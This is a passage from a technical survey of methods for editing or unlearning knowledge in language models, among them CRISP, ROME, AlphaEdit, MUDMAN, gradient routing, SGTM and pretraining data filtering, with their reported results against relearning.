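*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses training to determine the weight changes. It needs a forget set, such as abstracts on advanced virology, and a retain set of harmless text from the same field, such as general biology. It first ranks features by how many more tokens they are active on in the forget set than in the retain set, and takes the top ones. Of these, it keeps the features whose total activation is at least three times as high on the forget set as on the retain set.

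Unlike PISCES, CRISP doesn't need a person to check the features, so it sometimes chooses ones whose labels seem unrelated to the target. One feature chosen for hazardous biology in Gemma had a published label about flowers, and another had one about financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues looked at more of the text that activated them and found viral replication in the first case, and poisoning and terrorism in the second. A person checking labels might have rejected both features. Keeping them could help remove the target knowledge, but could also damage unrelated knowledge.

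CRISP then fine-tunes the model with a loss that penalises these features on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,j}\left[z_j^{(t)} + \lambda \, \bar{z}^{(t)}\right]$$

Here $z_j^{(t)}$ is the activation of chosen feature $j$ at token $t$, and $\bar{z}^{(t)}$ is the average activation of all the SAE's features at that token. Because of the second term, CRISP also penalizes features unrelated to the target to some extent. These activations can't fall below zero, so minimizing the loss can at most turn the features off, whereas PISCES goes past zero and pushes in the opposite direction.

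Two other terms limit the damage. One keeps the activations on the retain set close to those of the original model, as in RMU. The other does the same at the final layer for 20 harmless sentences about the field, such as an explanation of how vaccines work. These terms let CRISP learn to treat a feature differently in different contexts, for example by weakening a virus feature in an abstract about making a pathogen more transmissible but preserving it in a passage about the immune system. PISCES has no such term, and its edit takes effect wherever the neuron is active.

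Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and ELM on questions about hazardous biology, and on high school and college biology questions from MMLU, trying 200 settings per method:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: hazardous biology | Llama-3.1-8B: ordinary biology | Gemma-2-2B: hazardous biology | Gemma-2-2B: ordinary biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
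| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 27.8% | 48.8% |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 29.7% | 54.5% |

CRISP's main advantage is that it protects ordinary biology knowledge. Its retain set was harmless biology text, the kind that had undone some of CUT's unlearning. CRISP still brought accuracy on hazardous biology questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because it mainly penalises the features that separate hazardous biology from harmless biology.

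The CRISP model also wrote more fluently about the subject than the RMU model. Given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the CRISP model continued with a sensible sentence about viral proteins, while the RMU model produced a jumble of words. This comparison may slightly favour CRISP, because its 20 training sentences cover much the same topics as the fluency test. On Harry Potter, CRISP had a better overall score than RMU in Gemma but a worse one in Llama.

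Ashuach and colleagues say that some information may remain in the model, and they did not test relearning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* tested it on other concepts in Llama. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 84% before any edit, 37% after CRISP, and 76% after relearning.

### Which weights carry the change

PISCES and CRISP both choose their targets with dictionary features, but they change different parts of the model. PISCES stays close to the feature it targets. If the SAE rebuilt each vector perfectly, removing feature $f$ with direction $w_f$ would change a selected neuron's output vector to

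$$\bar{v}_i = v_i - (m_f^i + \mu \, \hat{m}_f)\, w_f$$

Removing each feature would be a rank-one edit if the dictionary reconstructed the selected vectors exactly. In practice, reconstruction error adds a different small change to each vector, so the full edit isn't low-rank.

CRISP can change weights many layers away from the features it suppresses. For hazardous biology in Llama, Ashuach and colleagues monitored features at every second layer from 4 to 28 but trained only weights in layers 3 to 9. Ten of the 13 monitored layers are above layer 9. Features in those ten layers become less active because they receive different input from the early layers, but the weights that produce them don't change. This could help explain why the knowledge returns so easily, since further training might only need to restore the input.

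The training used LoRA, which adds a low-rank change, here of rank eight, to each trained matrix. The loss does not require those eight directions to match the features. The loss in SSPU, the method of Wang and colleagues, comes closer to requiring this because it ties the weight changes to the subject's features.

Training against an SAE also makes that SAE an unreliable test of the result. CRISP trains the model to keep certain features' activations low, and the model can do this by representing the concept in directions that the SAE doesn't capture. Ashuach and colleagues don't report that this happened, but low feature activations don't rule it out. An editor should therefore train a new probe on the edited model's activations, preferably at layers that weren't included in the loss.

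## Changing low-rank weight directions and single weights

To change one fact, an editor can calculate a suitable direction from the fact itself, without a dictionary of concepts. ROME, which Meng and colleagues based on their causal tracing results, does this with a rank-one edit to a single matrix. Later methods extend the idea to thousands of facts, search for useful directions without starting from a fact, or select individual weights to change.

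### How ROME changes one fact

ROME treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k = (a_1, a_2, \dots)$ is the list of the neurons' activations at one token. The columns of $W$ are the neurons' output vectors, so the layer adds the value $Wk$ to the residual stream. To edit the model so that it outputs "golf" as LeBron James's sport, an editor needs a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for his key $k_*$ and changes the values of other keys as little as possible.

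To get the key, ROME runs the model on 50 texts, each a short random opening followed by the subject's name, and averages the activations at the name's last token. To get the value, it searches, without changing any weights, for an output vector that makes the model answer "golf" when substituted at that token. The search also penalizes changes to the model's continuation of "LeBron James is a".

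The last step is a least-squares problem. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of everything already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME minimises $\lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ was already the best fit without the constraint, which means that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Adding the constraint introduces a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, and the condition becomes

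$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first condition from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, gives $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and choosing $\Lambda$ so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ gives the edit:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The factor $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one, and the edit shifts every output vector along this direction. The factor $C^{-1}k_*$ determines how far each one shifts. $C$ is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting the mean), which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text.

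"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested single edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. When asked about the same relation for other subjects, the model preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just as reliably, but the model then preferred the true answer for other subjects only 40.4% of the time.

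### When two subjects have similar keys

A two-neuron layer shows where the side effects come from. Suppose its two output directions stand for basketball and golf, and both $W$ and $C$ are the identity matrix. LeBron's key is $(1, 0)$, so the layer outputs $(1, 0)$, which is pure basketball. The editor wants $v_* = (0, 1)$, and ROME adds

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

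A second athlete has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The edit changes the layer's output for this athlete from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 1.4)$, which removes the basketball component here too. The shift is the change made for LeBron multiplied by the dot product of the two keys, 0.6, so the side effect grows with their overlap.

A realistic $C$ reduces the damage. If the second athlete's direction is common in ordinary text, so that $C$ gives it ten times the weight of the perpendicular direction, $C^{-1}$ turns the edit partly away from it. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, turns the edit away completely. In the example it would replace $C^{-1}$ with the projection $P = I - k_2k_2^{\top}$, where $k_2$ is the second key. All three edits give LeBron golf, but they differ in what they do to the other athlete and in size, measured as the square root of the summed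 squared weight changes:

| How the edit treats the second key | Second athlete's output | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ is the identity | (0, 1.4) | 1.41 |
| $C$ gives its direction ten times the weight | (0.51, 0.89) | 1.68 |
| Projection away from it | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.77 |

Exact protection needs a larger edit because only the part of LeBron's key that is perpendicular to the second key can trigger the change. With keys of length one and an overlap of $s$, the edit has size $1.41/\sqrt{1 - s^2}$, which reaches about 10 at an overlap of 0.99. If LeBron's key lay entirely within the protected directions, no edit that protects them could work. Projection is therefore hardest to use on closely related subjects, where an editor most needs it.

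Fang and colleagues protect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. That many keys would normally leave no direction completely free in a layer with about 14,000 neurons, so they count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in the keys' covariance matrix is below 0.01. Their proof that preserved facts don't change is exact only when those eigenvalues are zero, and it covers only facts whose keys lie in the span of the sampled keys. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, which the example leaves out.

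### Thousands of facts at once

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, inserts many facts together. It stacks their keys into a matrix $K_1$ and the gaps between wanted and present outputs into a matrix $R$, and solves for all of them at once:

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\left(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $K_0$ holds the keys to preserve. The rank of $\Delta$ can be as high as the number of facts, so an edit for 1,000 facts is no longer usefully low-rank.

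MEMIT also spreads the edit over several consecutive layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. It first finds a target for the residual-stream vector after the last of these layers. With five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the change needed to reach that target, the second supplies a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last layer supplies the rest.

AlphaEdit adds its projection to MEMIT's formula. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in sequence and compared the results:

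| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, reworded prompt | True answer preferred for other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each score is based on comparing two answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT came close to that in the last column, which means they had destroyed almost all the knowledge it measures. AlphaEdit did much better but still lost over 20 points there, so its protection misses a good deal of that knowledge.

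Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores but found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether the edits or the published code caused this. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored between 46% and 52% on every measure. GPT-J's score for new answers then recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits. This is hard to explain if the first 5,000 edits had ruined the model, so the scores at 5,000 may partly reflect a fault in the test. The decline in Llama 3 8B is more convincing because its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

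AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma-2-2B, where the new answer won only 45% of the time after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because the formula doesn't account for a step in Gemma 2 that rescales each MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream. The same problem might have contributed to AlphaEdit's poor results when Gur-Arieh and colleagues used it to remove concepts from Gemma.

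### Knowledge as a link from subject to answer

These methods treat knowledge as a mapping from a subject to an answer, which suits single facts better than whole concepts. The mapping runs in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, as Meng and colleagues note. A concept such as uranium would already need many edits, and editing both directions adds more.

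A key also covers more than one fact. The activations at "James" are the same whichever question follows, so the new value has to encode LeBron's team, birthplace and height as well as his new sport. The "LeBron James is a" term in ROME's search only loosely protects the other facts. CounterFact wouldn't reveal any damage to them, because its specificity score is measured only on facts about other subjects.

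An edited fact can behave differently from one the model learned in training. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. They then translated the residual stream into vocabulary at each layer. "Germany" was the top word by layer 24 in the edited model, whereas nothing related to South Africa had reached the top ten until layer 39 in the original. In this one example, the edit looks more like an early override than a correction to how the model originally recalled the fact. The edit can also be visible in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the change to identify the edited layer.

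A single ROME edit can ruin a model. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to output that China is in Antarctica, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose 50-fold. Earlier work had linked such collapses to one-token subjects at the start of a prompt. For these subjects, the denominator in ROME's update, $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$, can be far smaller than usual, which makes the update enormous. An editor can check the denominator before applying the edit.

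### Removing a direction for every subject

ROME changes the output for one key. Directional ablation, which SWEET applies to selected heads and neurons, instead removes one output direction $d$ for every key. It subtracts $d\,(d^{\top}W)$ from the matrix, so the edit is rank-one, like ROME's. In the two-neuron example, ablating basketball changes LeBron's output from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and the second athlete's from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0, 0.8)$. Both changes are intended if the goal is to remove basketball altogether, but the change to the second athlete's output is a side effect if the goal is to remove one fact about LeBron.

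Ablating a direction $d$ from one matrix doesn't stop other layers from writing it. To keep $d$ out of the residual stream entirely, the editor has to make the same edit to the embedding matrix and to every attention and MLP output matrix, along with any bias terms. This also degrades everything else that uses $d$, so the method depends heavily on finding a direction specific to the target.

LoRA lets training choose the directions. It freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the update:

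$$W' = W + BA$$

A rank-eight update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how many directions can change, but the loss has to limit which subjects those changes affect.

ELM uses LoRA to remove concepts. Its loss is built from the model's own predictions with two kinds of prompt, one that presents the writer as an expert in the subject and one that presents a novice. For each possible next word $w$, the target is

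$$p_{\text{target}}(w) \propto p(w) \left(\frac{p(w \mid \text{novice})}{p(w \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose there are two candidate words, one hazardous and one harmless, and the model normally gives the hazardous word a probability of 60%. If it gives that word 80% as an expert and 20% as a novice, then with $\eta = 1$ the target is about 9%. ELM trains the update towards these targets on hazardous text, and towards the original predictions on retain text. The erased model therefore learns to sound like a novice, which doesn't require it to lose what the expert prompt drew on.

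*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared how editing and unlearning change the same weight matrices. It used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. After editing with AlphaEdit, the directions stayed closely aligned with the originals and the singular values changed moderately. After unlearning with ReLearn, a fine-tuning method, the singular values fell more sharply and the alignment varied more between layers. Luo and colleagues describe editing as a gentle rotation with slight rescaling, and unlearning as shrinking.

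The contrast rests on one main method for each goal, so it may reflect differences between AlphaEdit and ReLearn more than differences between the goals, especially since Luo and colleagues also trained ReLearn towards replacement facts. Rank-one edits aren't always rotations. In the two-neuron example, ROME's edit changes the identity matrix's singular values from 1 and 1 to 1.41 and 0. Shrinking a direction also isn't the same as deleting it, because a direction at a tenth of its old strength still carries the same information, which can be recovered by scaling it up again.

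### Finding components without choosing a fact

All the methods so far start from a target, but parameter decomposition first splits the weights into components and then looks for what each one does. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) breaks each matrix into many rank-one pieces and learns which ones each input needs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a rival method, which looks for directions that reconstruct the gradients for individual examples rather than the weights.

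*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the rank-one approach to a complete but tiny language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits a weight matrix into pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. Training favours pieces that sum to the original matrix, with few needed at any token. It also favours keeping the model's output about the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, even one that an adversary picks to do the most harm. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them.

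To test editing, Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write direction so that it promoted the letter "o", which turned the model's emoticons into surprised faces. A LoRA trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less but the rest of the data set more. The researchers say they picked this task because a few pieces seemed to handle only emoticons, so other edits would probably be harder.

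Another of their experiments is closer to removal. The model gave a closing ">" a probability of 54.7% after the text "< u , v". Deleting one piece cut this to 15.8%, deleting a different one cut it to 24.3%, and deleting both cut it to 4.6%. The probability shifted to other closing marks, so the model still predicted that something would close. These experiments don't show that the pieces correspond to facts. A longer adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal changed the output drastically, so the split is imperfect.

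Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sort components by how sharply the loss rises when they change. They write a matrix as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, p_i q_j^{\top}$$

The $q_j$ are eigenvectors of the covariance (like ROME's $C$) of the matrix's inputs, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$. The $p_i$ are eigenvectors of the covariance of the gradients at its output, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ estimates the average curvature along each component. The edit keeps the components with the largest products, enough to make up a set share of the total, and drops the rest.

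The reasoning is that each memorised passage depends sharply on a few weight directions, which differ from passage to passage. Averaged over millions of tokens, the loss looks flat along those directions but stays curved along directions that many inputs share. Merullo and colleagues kept the directions that account for 60% of the curvature in two MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, then prompted the model with the start of passages it had memorised. They compared this method with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to train a mask over single weights.

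| Edit | Pretraining passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Dropping flat components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Dropping small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The method did better than BalancedSubnet on quotations, which were not in BalancedSubnet's forget set. This suggests that the flat components are used for memorised text in general. But dropping small singular values, which needs no gradients, worked about as well in this model. Merullo and colleagues also used memorised examples to decide which layers to edit, so the method still relies on labels.

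The side effects are the most informative result for someone removing facts. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on factual questions asked without a source text and 66–74% on arithmetic. On one word problem, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, including a 78% drop on companies' chief executives, and barely changed on some common relations. The method could reduce a model's obscure knowledge in bulk, but an editor can't choose which obscure facts it removes.

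### Deciding weight by weight

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared deleting neurons with deleting single weights. They chose the neurons that were most active on the forget set and least active on the retain set, and scored each weight by the product of the activations before and after it. Deleting weights worked "dramatically better" than deleting neurons, and choosing the weights by gradient worked better still. They give no figures, and the test removed the ability to write Python from a model with 14 million parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about removing facts from larger models.

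Their method, MUDMAN, uses gradients to decide at every training step which weights may change. Let $g_u$ be a weight's gradient for the unlearning loss and $g_r$ its gradient for the loss on retain text. The rule, called disruption masking, keeps an unlearning update only when the two gradients have the same sign, so that their product is positive:

$$g = g_u \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,g_u g_r > 0\,]$$

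The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.

Training moves each weight against its gradient. If $g_u = 0.4$ and $g_r = 0.1$, lowering the weight reduces both the unlearning loss and the retaining loss, so MUDMAN lowers it. If $g_r$ is $-0.1$ instead, lowering the weight would harm performance on the retained text, so MUDMAN blocks the unlearning update to that weight. Because one batch gives a noisy estimate of $g_r$, MUDMAN uses a running average over earlier batches.

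MUDMAN takes the unlearning gradients from a copy of the model that it keeps training on the forget set. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning deactivates a circuit, after which the method can no longer use gradients to locate it. Training the copy reactivates the circuit there, so unlearning can continue to erase it from the main model. MUDMAN also rescales these gradients to a constant overall size, because they otherwise shrink late in training.

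Sondej and colleagues tested each method after a fixed amount of relearning, and report that MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a relearning copy. Most of the gain came from the masking rule. They adapted TAR to their own set-up and left out its first stage, so the full version might have come closer to MUDMAN's result.

The two gradients agree in sign for about half the weights, so MUDMAN can change about half of a matrix in one step. Choosing weights individually therefore doesn't make the edit small. Unlike ROME, MUDMAN doesn't treat a fact as one key and one value. The forget set alone defines the target, which makes MUDMAN easier to apply to a broad subject such as hazardous biology, if the forget set covers that subject well.

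MUDMAN also works best on a different matrix from the one ROME edits. Sondej and colleagues found that changing an MLP's second matrix, as ROME does, disrupted general performance too much for the unlearning it achieved. They had the most success with the first matrix, or the gate matrix in models that have one. Their explanation is that changing these matrices can switch a neuron off, and a neuron that is off passes no gradient, so further training can't easily revive it. If that is right, some of MUDMAN's resistance to relearning comes from neurons that are off but still have their output vectors intact. Sondej and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge only by fine-tuning, the attack that such neurons would resist best. Someone with the weights could instead activate those neurons directly and observe their outputs.

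## Placing knowledge in a removable part during training

Every method described so far starts with a finished model and requires finding which weights hold the target knowledge. A developer who controls training can avoid that search by choosing some weights in advance, training the model to store the target knowledge in them, and deleting those weights afterwards.

### How gradient routing works

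Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced this approach. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss $L$. For each quantity $v$ in the network, it finds how the loss depends on $v$ by adding up the effects through every quantity $u$ that uses $v$ directly. Gradient routing gives each of these links a weight $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

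The developer sets the weights separately for each training example. If all the weights equal 1, training proceeds as normal. A weight of 0 blocks the link, so the example can't change anything through it. The model still makes its predictions as usual, with every part running.

To remove a subject, the developer:

1. labels training text about the subject and adds extra neurons to some of the layers;
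2. trains the model from scratch, so that on chosen words in the labelled text the new neurons learn normally while the original neurons in those layers learn slowly, not at all, or even in reverse;
3. deletes the new neurons, then trains briefly on other text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tried gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When they labelled all of these stories, gradient routing resisted relearning only about as well as RMU, after a correction for general damage, and leaving the stories out of training worked better. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than RMU or leaving out the labelled stories, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

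Gradient routing still works when some labels are missing because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose an unlabelled sentence needs 2 units of "basketball", and the removable neurons have already learned to supply 1.8 of them. Only the missing 0.2 then drives learning in the rest of the model. In another experiment, they confined learning about the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. That coordinate also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

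The method worked less cleanly in a larger model, with 700 million parameters, where it routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69, but raised it on ordinary web text by 1.94. After repair training and a short relearning test on two biology documents, the removal was selective but small, with remaining increases of 0.18 on the hazardous biology text and 0.03 on the web text.

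### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a team drawn largely from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their largest model, which had 254 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The unwanted subject was biology, and training treated three kinds of text differently:

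| Text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

The procedure in the second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less harm. SGTM also changes where the mask applies. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations of a few layers, which disturbs the gradients of earlier weights and still lets labelled text change the MLP output vectors. SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then discards those for the protected weights.

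Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes into the rest of the model by training smaller models on stories in English and Spanish and removing Spanish. They define leakage as

$$\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage, which is the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.007. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, but the models ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters and the trend may not continue to useful sizes.

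The table compares SGTM with RMU and two ways of filtering the training data, all for the Wikipedia model. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A compute penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 5% less computation. The last column shows how much biology text the model needed in a relearning test to return to the level of one trained on everything.

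| Method | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Not given | Not given | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because the computation saved by filtering goes to training on other articles. Undoing SGTM took seven times as much text as undoing RMU. Some of this resistance could come from the SGTM model being slightly worse overall, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they stopped early, at the same general loss. In that comparison, the SGTM model recovered the removed knowledge in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. They didn't repeat this check for RMU, but a 5% penalty seems too small to explain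 a sevenfold difference.

All these results concern how well the models predict text. The models were too small for a useful test on questions about hazardous biology.

### One removable module for each subject

Because the knowledge sits in known weights, a developer could give trusted users the whole model and everyone else a version with those weights deleted. SGTM's default settings don't suit this because the model learned biology poorly, with a penalty of 85% even before deletion. Looser masking cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, and deletion then raised it to 88%.

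*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that adds a small removable MLP module to every layer for each sensitive subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. Text about a subject always updates that subject's modules, but in the paper's 800-million-parameter model it also updated the shared weights about half the time. Updating the shared weights as well helps the model know the subject well when its modules are on.

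GRAM was tested on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With a module switched off, a GRAM model performed much like a model trained without text on that module's subject. One GRAM training run provided five combinations of subjects, which would take five runs with data filtering. The performance gap between removed and retained subjects was wider in larger models.

With complete labels, the simpler method of training a clean model and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject did about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when half the labels were missing. Its loss on removed subjects then matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering and adapters both matched one 85% of the way through. GRAM's relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would resist a determined attacker. Roland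 and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would blur the separation.

The approach can be used on behaviour as well as facts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to behaviour that a model learns during reinforcement learning, with one adapter to keep and another to delete.

### Leaving the text out

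Filtering the training data is an alternative to a removable part. If a model is never trained on a subject, there is no knowledge of it to locate or delete. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for biological models. For example, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans.

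In the largest public test on language models, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their pipeline searches every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. Documents with at least two such terms go to a small classifier, which decides whether to drop them. More than 90% of documents pass the search, so the classifier adds less than 1% to the compute used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document the search flags, about 8% of the total.

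The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over ten times more than the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. The 300 million tokens can't be compared with the 85 million that undid the weak filter in the SGTM experiment, because the models, the text and the measure of recovery differ.

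A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles activations on harmful text much as RMU does, prevented this. But no combination of defences held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

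The other weakness is that the labels can be wrong. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents discards less harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge this way and preserved more of the models' other knowledge than document filtering did. In their largest models, filtering multiplied the computation needed to learn about medicine by 7,000. *DETER* (2026) filters medical text and also trains the model against it during pretraining, but its experiments stop at about one billion parameters.

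### Two students with the same answers

Distillation can produce a clean model without filtering all the data, because a student that copies a teacher's outputs may never learn what those outputs don't show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether the student's starting weights matter.

Researchers trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a clean model of the same design on English only. They then trained two students to copy the clean model's word probabilities on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the clean model almost perfectly by the end of training.

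Finally, they fine-tuned both students and the clean model on Korean for up to 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the clean model learned it. The same thing happened when the unwanted skills were multiplication and division and the models kept addition and subtraction.

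This is stronger evidence than Kodama and colleagues' result with small Boolean networks, where the distilled student was never trained on the target clause. In this experiment, both students were trained on the same text with the same teacher, so only their starting weights can explain the difference. Testing their answers before relearning would not have told them apart.

Most unlearning methods train a model to produce outputs like a clean model's. This experiment tested that approach under the best possible conditions, with a real clean model to copy, and the trained model could still readily relearn the removed knowledge. This result helps explain why the choice of neurons made no difference in the controlled experiment on 10% of MLP output vectors, which measured only outputs.

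One member of the team argues in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that lasting removal after training may be impossible with little compute, because the same weights support many abilities. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested training on outputs rather than calculated edits to particular weights, and half of the bilingual model's training text was in Korean, a far larger share than any hazardous subject would have. But the edits tested for relearning give little reason for optimism, since Llama regained most of its knowledge of the removed concepts even after PISCES.

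Lee, Foote and colleagues turned the finding into a method. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method such as RMU, then distil the result into a new model with random weights. The new model relearns much more slowly than the unlearned one. To save computation, a variant called UNDO only partly erases the old weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

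Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. With $\alpha = 0.6$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value, and distillation then repairs the damage. Larger values of $\alpha$ slow relearning, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining took and needed labels for 0.01% of the training text.

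The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model. UNDO slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by about 5 points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that their distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

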